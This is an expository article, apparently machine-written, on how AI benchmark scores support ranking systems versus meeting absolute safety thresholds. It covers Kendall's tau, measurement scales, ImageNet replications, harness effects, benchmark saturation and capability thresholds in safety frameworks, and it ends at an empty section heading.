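# Rank order and absolute thresholds in AI evaluation scores

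## How evaluation scores are used to order systems and to set thresholds

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer, university group or government institute runs to find out what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. A benchmark is an evaluation with standard tasks and marking rules, so that many systems can take the same test. Most evaluations produce a numerical score, which people use to rank systems. People also set thresholds, which are scores tied to a decision or a label. For example, a model that scores above a threshold may count as dangerous enough to need safeguards, or as safe enough to release.

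Ordering systems by score requires different evidence from checking whether a score meets a threshold. A bathroom scale that reads five kilos heavy can still rank people correctly from lightest to heaviest, but an attendant who uses it to enforce an 80-kilo limit on a ride will turn away people who weigh 77. Evaluation scores can go wrong in the same way, and the error may change each time somebody updates the test.

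### How one number comes about

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) presents a benchmark of 615 questions with a fairly typical design. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of equally weighted criteria for a good answer. The model under test writes an answer, and a second language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The model's score on a question is the share of criteria met, and its "Standard" score is the mean over all questions. The stricter "Complete Answer" score is the share of questions on which the answer met every criterion.

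Ranking models by Complete Answer score instead of Standard score can reverse their order. Suppose every rubric has ten criteria. A model that meets nine of them on every question has a Standard score of 90% and a Complete Answer score of 0%. A model that meets all ten on half of the questions and five on the other half has a Standard score of 75% and a Complete Answer score of 50%.

An evaluation harness is the software and settings that determine how a model is run, including what instructions it receives, whether it sees worked examples, and which tools and how much computing time it may use. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, shows how much the harness can affect rankings. Its researchers tested models without examples and compared the results with those of HELM, a Stanford University evaluation suite that supplies a few examples first. On four benchmarks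 where the model writes freely and its answer must match a label exactly, the two sets of results had a mean Spearman correlation (a measure of agreement between rankings, with 1 for identical ones) of 0.25, compared with 0.74 on the ten other benchmarks they shared. The researchers think output format is the likely cause, since a model can know the answer but lose the mark for how it writes it.

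Scores also depend on how the answer key was made. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) studied a benchmark in six languages, where a default software setting resolved disagreements between human annotators by the annotators' position in the file. The resulting key matched annotator A's markings more often than annotator B's in all six languages, by 2.7 to 12.9 points. A system that drew boundaries as A did therefore scored higher, although neither annotator was more correct.

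Developers who want to combine results from many benchmarks into one figure must also put them on a common scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one method. For each benchmark, the developers choose two reference scores. The lower, *f*, is the score of a model they want at least to match, and the upper, *h*, is the score of a stronger model that serves as the target. A raw score *s* then becomes (*s* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*), so the lower reference maps to 0 and the upper to 1. With references of 40 and 80, a raw score of 70 becomes 0.75. If the developers choose a stronger target model that scores 90, the same 70 becomes 0.60. The report therefore warns that its aggregate scores are comparable only when the references are the same.

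Combining scores from several benchmarks also requires choosing how much weight to give each one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to average scores from many benchmarks, and it acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight, even though the questions stay the same.

### A leaderboard and a safety framework

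A firm that wants a model for market analysis can choose the highest-scoring model it can afford from the leaderboard of a business benchmark. The firm needs the model at 70% to be better at the work than the model at 65%, but it does not need to know whether 70% is good in any absolute sense.

Safety frameworks, in which AI developers commit to test for dangerous capabilities and add protections once a model has them, use evaluations to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of these frameworks by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for such capabilities, quotes version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under that framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.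 OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. This requirement doesn't depend on a model's rank, so it could apply to every model on a leaderboard or to none of them.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes several kinds of threshold that developers can use. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure. But better algorithms can make a smaller model dangerous, so the Forum recommends compute thresholds at most as a first filter. Capability thresholds specify something that a model can do. Outcome thresholds are defined by whether the model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to an intolerable result. Risk thresholds would be the most direct, since they limit the probability and size of the harm itself. Aviation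 regulators can set one as a rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of failures, which AI developers lack.

Capability serves as a compromise proxy for risk because it is more closely tied to harm than compute is, and easier to measure than the harm itself. Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared use capability thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use.

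One drawback of this substitution, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, is that a capability threshold on its own can miss how people will use a system after release. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues more broadly that safety scores depend on chains of proxies whose validity their makers assume without justification. With a biology test, for example, somebody has to infer from correct answers that a system would give a novice practical help, and from that help that an attack is more likely. A few developers write numerical limits into their frameworks, and those limits depend on every inference in the chain.

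### The level behind the score

A buyer or a safety team wants to know a system's real capability or safety. This underlying level, written θ, cannot be observed directly, and the score is evidence about it. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) presents its scores as reflecting observed performance and does not claim to have measured competence.

Treating θ as one number is a simplification. *AI Cartography* (2026) gives a short proof that two systems can have the same benchmark total but different strengths and weaknesses. The simplification does the least harm when θ represents a narrow skill, such as one kind of laboratory planning.

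With θ in place, the terms that the rest of the argument needs are short.

- Rank-order validity is the property of a score that puts systems in the order in which they really stand: where θ is higher for system *i* than for system *j*, the score is higher too.
- A threshold is a fixed value on the score at which a decision or a label changes.
- Threshold calibration is the agreement between what people take the threshold to mean and what is true of systems that score at it. If 60% on a biology test carries the label "can help a novice", then systems at 60% should in fact be able to help a novice.
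- Threshold drift is a change over time in the θ that a fixed threshold value corresponds to. If a stricter judge replaces the old one, next year's systems may need more real skill to reach the same 60%.

The study of measurement has long separated rank order from absolute level. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) compares language models' ratings of manuscripts with human ratings. It treats "rank correspondence" and "level agreement" as distinct properties because two raters can order the papers the same way while one consistently gives higher scores.

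### What the units can support

Most benchmarks are collections of tasks that somebody thought worth including, and the score is the share that a system gets right. These scores support a rough ordering of systems and can record milestones, such as the first time any system solves a particular problem. They give much weaker support to claims that progress is slowing down or that systems have come most of the way to expert skill, because how much a point represents depends on which tasks the designers chose. On a test of 300 problems, a 20-point jump means 60 more problems solved, and one new technique may account for all of them. If the designers had included more problems of that kind, the same advance would have looked larger. Units that exist outside the test, such as the hours a skilled person needs for the tasks a system can complete, give better support to claims about the pace or extent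 of progress.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens addressed the general form of this question in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which classified scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing what they represent. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, records only which of two things has more of a property, so any change that keeps the order is harmless. An interval scale also records the size of differences, so it permits only changes of the form *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the rule Stevens drew from this scheme, that one should use only statistics that stay the same under every permitted change.

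The rule applies even to simple averages. If one system scores 50 on each of two benchmarks and another scores 20 and 70, the first has the higher mean, 50 against 45. Squaring every score preserves the order on each benchmark but gives the second system the higher mean, 2,650 against 2,500. If the scores are only ordinal, there is no reason to prefer the first calculation to the second. Stevens classed raw test scores as ordinal, alongside mineral hardness and street numbers, in a 1959 table reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*. As an example of an interval scale in AI, *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a hypothetical capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together.

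Some statisticians reject Stevens's scheme of scale types as a guide to practice. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that its users ignore criticisms as old as the scheme itself and decades of later work in data analysis. Stevens himself was less strict than his rule against taking means on ordinal scales, and granted that such means often lead to fruitful results. Averaging scores across benchmarks is therefore defensible, but it assumes something about the size of the steps between scores, and a conclusion that fails when that assumption changes deserves little trust.

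*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) attempts to build better units for scores. It gives systems sequences to continue and measures the difficulty of each in bits. The difficulty is roughly the information content of the most economical instruction that makes a small reference language model produce the continuation, plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes. Each additional bit doubles the bound on the search for an answer, and the scale has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful as well as differences. Across twelve systems, items with more bits were harder (the Spearman correlation between bits and performance was −0.79). However, the bits depend on the chosen reference model, and continuing sequences is quite different from most of what safety frameworks address.

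A threshold can be set on an ordinal scale. Minerals rated about 5.5 or higher on the Mohs hardness scale scratch window glass, whatever the size of the step from 5 to 6. But the threshold works only as long as the number corresponds to the same fact. A reading of 100 degrees means boiling water in Celsius but a hot afternoon in Fahrenheit, even though both scales rank temperatures in the same order.

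### Comparison with others or with a description

A score can be interpreted by comparing the test taker with others or by describing what the test taker can do. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an essay by the testing specialist James Popham, explains the difference with a spelling test on 250 hard words. If a pupil gets 90% right, the criterion-referenced interpretation is that the pupil has mastered about 90% of the list. The norm-referenced interpretation places the same pupil at the 78th percentile, or the 30th, depending on how well a comparison group did. Popham insists that these terms describe interpretations of a score, since the same test allows both.

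A leaderboard rank is norm-referenced, meaning that it depends on how other models score, so a model can lose third place when a competitor releases a better one. A threshold such as "can help a novice create a known biological threat" is criterion-referenced, because whether a model meets it doesn't depend on other models' scores.

*Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) traces how the word "criterion" shifted from its first meaning, a description of behaviour at each point along a scale, to a second, the pass mark. A pass mark alone describes very little. Glass compared two items from the Stanford Reading Test that served the same narrow objective, in which pupils heard a word and marked it among three. Of second-grade pupils, 56% found "firm" and 88% found "girl". A standard of eight right out of ten would therefore be demanding with items like "firm" and lenient with items like "girl".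 Glass argued that such marks can only be set arbitrarily, but his example supports a narrower claim, that a pass mark has no meaning apart from the items it applies to.

### Counting pairs with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau, a statistic that Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, measures the degree of rank-order validity by comparing two orderings of the same systems. It is the difference between the number of pairs that the two orderings place in the same order and the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* systems. Without ties, tau runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical orders.

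Suppose the true order of four systems, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, and a benchmark scores them 82, 71, 74 and 60.

| Pair | Really better | Higher score | Same way round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A (82 to 71) | yes |
| A and C | A | A (82 to 74) | yes |
| A and D | A | A (82 to 60) | yes |
| B and C | B | C (74 to 71) | no |
| B and D | B | B (71 to 60) | yes |
| C and D | C | C (74 to 60) | yes |

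Five pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. With so few systems, a single reversal lowers tau by about 0.33. Tau doesn't reflect how far apart two systems are or where they stand in the table, so a swap at the top, which may decide what a firm buys, counts as much as a swap at the bottom. Tau does suit an ordinal scale, because it doesn't treat successive ranks as equally far apart, which was Stevens's complaint in 1946 about the usual rank correlation.

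Since θ can't be observed, nobody can fill in the second column for real systems. Researchers use another measurement instead, such as a different benchmark, a different judge or the same benchmark in a different harness. A high tau then means that the two measurements agree, but measurements that share a flaw can also agree closely.

If a stricter judge scores every system 15 points lower, the scores become 67, 56, 59 and 45. The order is unchanged, so tau is still 0.67. But three of the four systems were above a threshold of 70 under the old judge, and none is under the new one.

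## When a score orders systems correctly

People who say that a benchmark ranks AI systems correctly may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest is that the order is stable, meaning that testers would get the same order with new questions of the same kind. A stronger claim is that the order holds across tests, so that the system that leads on one coding benchmark also leads on others, or on the same benchmark in a different harness. The strongest is rank-order validity, which means that the scores are in the same order as the systems' underlying levels, θ.

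A score can order systems the same way on new questions and across tests without ordering them by the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose the writers of a chemistry quiz tend to make the correct option the longest one. Systems that favour long options will do well on the quiz and on new questions by the same writers, so the order is stable. If other quiz writers have the same habit, the order also agrees across quizzes. But the systems at the top may know less chemistry than those below them.

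Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what each step requires. The first, generalization, needs enough test items, drawn at random from one population and independent of the models. The second, extrapolation, needs performance that holds up across related tasks, data and scoring rules. The third, conceptualization, extends the result from a set of benchmarks to the task people have in mind, such as recognising what is in a picture. It rests mostly on argument about whether the questions, data and scoring rule capture that task. They state each step for both ranks and absolute scores, and a step can succeed for ranks but fail for scores. Their main example is ImageNet.

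### ImageNet and its copies

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In the ImageNet challenge, a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. For most of the 2010s, researchers treated results on the challenge as a measure of progress in computer vision, and they reused the same test photographs for years. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* summarises the argument of benchmark critics, who expect such reuse to produce models that exploit quirks of the test set and scores that overstate the models' ability.

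Recht and colleagues tested that expectation in 2019. They collected new pictures by a procedure that mirrored the original one, then ran well-known models such as AlexNet and ResNet on them. Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost exactly the same order. A model with 80% accuracy on the old pictures would have had between 66% and 69% on the new ones. It would have met a 75% requirement on the old set and missed it on the new one, but a buyer who only wanted the best model would have made the same choice with either set.

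Newer and more accurate models lost less accuracy when the pictures changed. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old pictures, the later models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the losses to slight differences in how the two sets of pictures were collected, which made the new set harder.

Because the new pictures came from nearly the same source as the old ones, this experiment mainly supports the claim of stability. Other studies moved further from the original data. Kornblith and colleagues evaluated 16 models trained on ImageNet on different image-classification tasks, and the ranking carried over almost perfectly, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset called ImageNot to contrast with ImageNet. According to Salaudeen's lecture slides, *What Benchmarks Really Measure*, its pictures come from a web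 crawl, its classes do not overlap with ImageNet's, and its labels come from AI models. Salaudeen and Hardt trained six prominent learning algorithms on it. Absolute accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet, but the order was stable, and each algorithm improved on its predecessors by about as much as it had on ImageNet.

Small corruptions of the pictures sharply reduce accuracy, which raises doubts about how far these results extend beyond the original data. The gaps between models are also less stable than their order. About a fifth of ImageNet pictures have more than one plausible label. When experts supplied several labels per picture, the gains from one model to the next shrank, but rankings remained largely consistent across scoring rules.

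Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which models are better at image classification in general, but not claims about their absolute error rates. The ranking claim requires weaker assumptions. A harder test lowers every score, but the order stays the same unless a model's score drops so much more than a lower-ranked model's that it falls below it (a later section gives the mathematics).

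This argument depends on the change affecting all the models in roughly the same way. Koyejo therefore treats the ImageNet result as proof that an order can survive such a change, and warns against reading it as a general law about benchmarks. He says that training aimed at the test, systems that collect points without doing the task, and tests that have become too easy can also disturb the order.

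### Comparing methods and comparing models

The ImageNot experiment compared learning algorithms by training them on the same pictures, so a difference in results could be credited to the algorithm. A language model leaderboard compares finished products that different companies trained on different, mostly undisclosed data.

Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase (2025), in *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models*, argue that people often confuse these two uses of a dataset. Evaluating a method means comparing algorithms under controlled conditions. It depends mainly on relative order, and distortions that don't depend on the model don't change this order. Evaluating a model means finding out what one fixed system can do, which requires a valid absolute score. Contamination (test questions in the training data) or a mismatch between the test and the intended task can bias that score. They use simple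 formulas and synthetic experiments to show that confusing the two uses can reverse the ranking of methods as well as misrepresent what a model can do.

Suppose training method A produces models that score 5 points higher than method B's when both start from the same data. The company using method B has also trained its model on many questions like those in the test, which raises the model's score by 12 points. The leaderboard then shows B's model 7 points ahead, and a researcher who reads it as a comparison of methods will adopt the worse one.

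| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with equal preparation | 65 | 60 |
| Gain from practice on similar questions | 0 | 12 |
| Score on the leaderboard | 65 | 72 |

The leaderboard also misleads a buyer if practice made B's model better only at questions in the style of the test. The model's lead is then an artefact, and rank-order validity has failed for models as well as for methods. But if the model has become better at the buyer's work, it may well be the right purchase. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which of these happened. Salaudeen makes the related point that rankings of present-day language models are hard to interpret, because outsiders know too little about how the models were made to draw conclusions about methods.

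In *Measuring the Ruler*, Schmon extends this idea to capability, arguing that a score supports a claim about reasoning or programming skill only once somebody has validated that benchmark for that system, because two systems that were optimised differently can reach the same score in different ways. Few leaderboards could meet this standard for every entry, but it identifies the weak point in inferring θ from agreement between tests, since every test in a comparison may reward the same kind of preparation.

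### New evidence that order outlasts level

*Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul's paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, draws a prediction from the argument that rankings should hold when a test is changed but keeps its structure, and that performance should collapse when the structure is altered. The abstract reports that rankings within a cohort of models changed little under paraphrasing, with Kendall's tau above 0.9 across 264,761 reworded questions.

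For the second half of the prediction, Paul cites drops in score between a benchmark and its successor. On SWE-bench, where systems repair faults in real software, the score fell from 93.9% on the Verified version to 77.8% on the Pro version, but the ranking stayed the same. On ARC-AGI, which tests reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, the score fell from 84.6% on the second version to 0.37% on the third.

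The paraphrase result is good evidence of stability, since rewording a question doesn't change the task. The more similar the models in each cohort were, the more we can infer from it about closely matched models. The drops in score on successor tests are harder to interpret. Designers make these tests more difficult on purpose, so we would expect lower scores even if the first benchmark had measured capability well. The two ARC-AGI figures also match the best results of two different systems, so the difference between them may not be the drop for any single system.

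Paul also found that two models that both scored 100% on a benchmark differed about fortyfold in their sensitivity to paraphrasing. Their scores tie, although one model is much less dependable when a user words the question differently.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows order and level in more detail on one test. It measures whether a language model can tell how urgently a patient needs care, on a four-step scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The test combines 914 cases from five earlier datasets, including posts to a medical forum and short case descriptions written by clinicians. Emergency physicians rated most of the cases, with five physicians rating each one. The main accuracy figures come from 527 cases with a single clear answer. Twelve models scored between 53.3% and 85.3% on these cases when they had to choose one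 of the four levels.

Linzmayer and colleagues then removed each of the five sources in turn and ranked the models again. Individual scores moved by up to 13.5 percentage points, but the order changed much less. Tau against the full ranking was between 0.76 and 0.97, and the same models stayed first and last. Separately, they gave the four levels of urgency equal weight, which lowered every model's accuracy and produced a tau of 0.82.

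Part of the agreement in these figures is built in, because each reduced test shares most of its questions with the full one. Three of the sources contribute only 19, 34 and 44 of the 527 cases, and removing any one of them gave a tau of 0.97. Removing the forum posts, which make up about a third of the cases and separate the models most widely, changed the ranking most. GPT-5-mini then fell from third place to eighth. The models in third to sixth place had been within two points of one another, so small changes in their scores could change their order.

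Linzmayer and colleagues also had the same models write an ordinary reply to the patient in each of the same 527 cases, and a judge decided how much urgency each reply conveyed. The order did not carry over well. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from first place to sixth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from eighth to first. Counting pairs in the published results gives a tau of 0.33 between the two rankings. For the six models that did best at choosing a level, tau is −0.07, about what one would expect by chance.

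The judge is unlikely to explain much of this, because it agreed with human raters at least as often as they agreed with each other. Linzmayer and colleagues think one format tests whether a model knows the right level of care and the other tests whether it communicates it. In conversation, every model recommended unnecessary urgent care less often and understated the urgency more often. A common failure in emergencies was to open with milder advice, such as calling a doctor, and explain only further down when to go to the emergency department. If the formats do test different things, both rankings may be valid, each for its own θ. The ranking was robust to changes in the mix of cases, but not to a change in what the model had to do.

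### Unequal preparation

Rankings of language models are far less consistent than those of the image classifiers. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) ranked 61 models from six families on each of 24 benchmarks, which covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. They then calculated tau for all 276 pairs of benchmarks. The mean was 0.52, so if there were no ties, two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order on average.

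Similar subject matter did not make benchmarks agree much more closely on rankings. The two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55 with each other. NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, had a mean tau of only 0.23 with the rest.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came largely from differences in training data, which resembles a given test more closely for some models than for others, rather than from differences in the models' talents. To check, they gave every model the same additional training (fine-tuning) on each benchmark's own training examples before testing it. This took 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. Mean tau rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put 88% of pairs of models in the same order, on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the mean tau for NQ-Open rose from 0.23 to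 0.74.

Principal component analysis of the whole table of scores supports the same conclusion. This method finds the single underlying dimension that accounts for as much of the variation in the scores as possible. That dimension accounted for 70% of the variation before the common training and 86% afterwards. Much of the apparent variety in the systems' strengths therefore seems to have come from differences in prior practice.

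The result has some limitations. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and most of the benchmarks were multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues left out six candidate benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Excluding them may have raised the agreement among the remaining benchmarks.

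The common training also changes the ranking to one of model potential, which is Zhang and colleagues' term for what a model could do after training for a task. This is the ranking a firm needs if it intends to fine-tune a model on its own data. But a firm that will use the model as it comes needs the order before fine-tuning, and the benchmarks' poor agreement on that order remains a problem.

### Harness settings

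Besides a model's preparation, the evaluator's choices can change the order, even when the models and questions are fixed. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three openly available models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks of truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and excessive refusal. It varied the wording of the instructions, how randomly the model picks its words, the number of worked examples, and how the answer is extracted. An evaluator can extract an answer by letting the model write freely and searching the text for a label, or by calculating which of the listed answers the model assigns the highest probability. All the settings came from existing practice, and on four of the benchmarks they gave 48 combinations on which all three models could be compared.

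For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted how many combinations of settings produced a ranking that differed from the majority ranking. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the most contested pair split 25 to 23. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, an evaluator could obtain all six possible orderings of the three models by choosing the settings. Five remained possible after Li and colleagues removed the less standard settings.

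As with the two formats of AcuityBench, some of these reversals arise because picking the most probable answer from a list is a different task from writing one. On TruthfulQA, all 12 combinations that used the probability method gave the same order. But 13 of the 36 that used free writing still ordered at least one pair of systems differently from the majority, and on XSTest all six possible orderings appeared within free writing alone.

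A smaller check in the same study shows why it helps to distinguish a ranking's stability across questions from its agreement across settings. Li and colleagues drew three random subsets of the TruthfulQA questions, each containing 80% of them, and tested the models on each subset under four basic combinations of settings. Within each combination, the models ranked in the same order on every subset, apart from one tie. An evaluator who resampled the questions under only one combination would have concluded that the ranking was reliable, even though another evaluator using different settings could have concluded the same about a different ranking.

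Li and colleagues limit their findings to this small grid, and three models of similar size are hard for any test to rank. But evidence from much stronger systems suggests that the problem is more general. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines results on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems. Most entries there combine a model with a harness that lets it read files, run programs and edit code. Changing the harness moved a single model's score by as much as 29.8 percentage points, more than the gap between the first and thirtieth entries on the leaderboard. The best harness also varied from model to model. A ranking of these entries therefore compares combinations of model and harness, and it may not match the ranking of the models alone.

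### Leaders that a benchmark cannot separate

Rankings can also fail because the systems have become too similar for the test to tell apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures this with a saturation index, which compares the spread of scores among the top models with the uncertainty in a difference between two of them. If *R* is the first divided by the second, the index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²),

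so it approaches 1 when the leaders are indistinguishable and 0 when they are far apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top models were within 1 point of one another and the uncertainty was about 3.4 points. This gives *R* ≈ 0.30 and *S* ≈ 0.92. Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and much harder collection of questions, had an *R* of 1.23 and an index of 0.22.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes in its survey of evaluation failures that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation by this measure. Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often than recent ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

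*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) sorts the top entries on three AI agent leaderboards into tiers, going down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 percentage points and formed three tiers in September 2024, but by September 2026 they spanned 3.6 points and formed one. The top ten also formed a single tier on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and two tiers on OSWorld-Verified, which tests operating a computer. No agent on any of the three leaderboards differed significantly from its immediate neighbour.

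Dong and colleagues checked that their statistical test was not simply too weak. On SWE-bench Verified, the test could detect a difference of about 6.3 points 80% of the time, while the largest gap between adjacent systems in the top ten was 1.4 points.

Errors in the benchmark's marking also make its ranking less reliable. SWE-bench accepts a repair if it passes a set of software tests, and some faulty repairs get through. A stricter set of tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted repairs, and between 10.8% and 23.2% across the top thirty agents. The corrected leaderboard agreed with the original at a tau of only 0.51. Of 18 neighbouring pairs with different scores, 8 changed places. When Dong and colleagues instead deleted the same share of each agent's successes at random, about 8 pairs also changed places, so the correction changed the order of neighbours no more than noise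 would have.

Better marking did shrink the leading group from 23 agents to 5. It revealed a difference between groups that the original scores had hidden, but still gave no reason to prefer one agent to another within a group. *Coding Agents Have Converged* reports a similar pattern using a different method. The top entries all solve the same 285 of the 500 problems and all fail the same 51, so the remaining 164 determine their order. The paper finds two or three tiers, depending on how strictly it corrects for the number of comparisons, and warns against treating the members of a tier as equals, because the data are just too coarse to show which is better.

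The usual remedy is a harder set of problems, but the existing results may already contain some of the lost information. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests that have no single right answer, only better and worse solutions. When models are scored by contest performance, the top ten form three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs as pass or fail, counting a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten fell into a single tier. Nearly half of all the runs had beaten the median human, and the pass-or-fail score didn't show which had done so narrowly and which by a wide margin.

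Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level separated the newer models into two tiers, but it also gave 89% of the earlier models a score of zero on every contest. A pass mark distinguishes between systems near it, but systems well above it all get the same score, as do systems well below it. Scores that kept the size of the margin separated the newer models better and still gave the earlier ones a meaningful order.

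### Why a wide range of systems raises the correlation

ALE-Bench also shows that a high rank correlation can be misleading on its own. Among 95 models released from 2026 on, the pass-or-fail score against the median human agreed with the models' contest ratings at a tau of 0.91, but the same score could not separate any of the top ten.

Tau gives every pair of systems the same weight, and in a large and varied collection most pairs are easy to order. Suppose a collection has ten generations of AI systems, with ten systems in each, and every system is clearly better than all those from earlier generations. The hundred systems make 4,950 pairs, of which 4,500 are from different generations and only 450 are from the same one. A benchmark that orders every pair from different generations correctly, but orders pairs within a generation at random, will typically get half of the 450 close pairs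 right and half wrong. These cancel out, so tau is 4,500/4,950, or 0.91.

For *g* generations of *m* systems each, the same reasoning gives

τ = *m*(*g* − 1)/(*gm* − 1).

The benchmark's correlation increases as *g* grows, even though the benchmark itself does not improve. The last column below shows what happens if the benchmark orders every close pair incorrectly.

| Generations of ten systems | Tau if close pairs are random | Tau if every close pair is reversed |
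|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

A benchmark that is wrong about every close comparison can thus have a tau of 0.82, provided the collection covers enough progress. The ImageNet replication also covered a lot of progress, since it included models from before and after much of the fall in the challenge's reported error rates, from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The models kept their order on new pictures, which is informative because a badly flawed test could have misordered even models that differed greatly. But this is much stronger evidence for the ranking of AlexNet against ResNet than for the ranking of two models released in the same month.

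A low correlation among similar systems may only mean that they are too close for the benchmark to separate. SWE-bench Verified fails to order its top ten, but it may still be useful for comparing a leading agent with one from two years earlier. By contrast, the mean tau of 0.52 that Zhang and colleagues found before fine-tuning is worse than it sounds, because their models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which should have made many of the comparisons easy.

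The difficult pairs matter most for a threshold. If a safety team draws a line through the middle of the sixth generation in the example, the ten systems near the line form only 45 of the 4,950 pairs. A benchmark that ordered all 45 wrongly and every other pair correctly would still have a tau of 0.98. A team relying on that benchmark could apply safeguards to the five weaker systems of the ten and release the five more dangerous ones without them.

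A more useful check is to calculate the agreement only among systems that score near the threshold, and to report how large a difference the test can detect there. This leaves few systems to compare, and their scores will differ little. On a benchmark as precise as SWE-bench Verified, a system 2 points above a threshold and another 2 points below it would usually be statistically tied. Separating them takes more tasks, repeated runs, or a score that records how well each task was done.

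## What it takes for a threshold to mean what it says

A benchmark can order every system near a threshold correctly even if the threshold is in the wrong place. A developer that labels a score of 60% on a biology test "can help a novice" is making one claim about the test, that the score reflects a certain level of skill, θ, and another about the world, that a model with that much skill would make a real difference to a novice who wanted to produce a dangerous virus. The label is accurate only if both claims are true, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

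### From a score to a consequence

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a guide from Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, describes how to turn scores into a capability level. Testers sort tasks by difficulty, run each one several times, and plot the system's success rate at each difficulty. The rate is usually close to 100% on easy tasks, drops through a middle range, and ends near zero. The testers choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and find the difficulty at which the curve falls to that rate.

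The chosen rate can decide which of two systems counts as more capable, as in this invented example.

| Difficulty level | Success rate of system A | Success rate of system B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 2 | 85% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 12% | 6% |
| 5 | 2% | 0% |

A reaches level 4 and B reaches level 3 when the required success rate is 10%, but raising the rate to 50% drops A to level 2 and leaves B at level 3. The right rate depends on the harm. Attackers who can retry easily and unnoticed can use a system that succeeds one time in ten, but attackers who get a single attempt need a more reliable one.

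Evidence for the capability level comes from the test and from other measurements of the same skill. The tasks need a well-defined difficulty, and the testers need to repeat the runs under controlled conditions. They should also check that the system hasn't seen the answers. The harness should be good, because a system that fails in a poor one may succeed for a more persistent user.

None of this shows what harm the system could do. For that, Irregular uses threat modelling, which means working out what capabilities a harmful act would require. Any one of several combinations of skills is usually enough for a system to pose the risk. Irregular gives the example of an autonomous agent that attacks large corporate networks. A system that can only write deceptive emails is irrelevant to this threat, but the risk changes dramatically if it also has basic skill in exploiting software flaws and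 moving through a network. A threshold on the email score alone would miss that change.

A threat model is an argument by experts, so it needs checking against what happens when people use real systems. Researchers who build prediction models for hospitals routinely do this kind of checking. They call getting the order right "discrimination" and getting the level right "calibration".

### Discrimination and calibration

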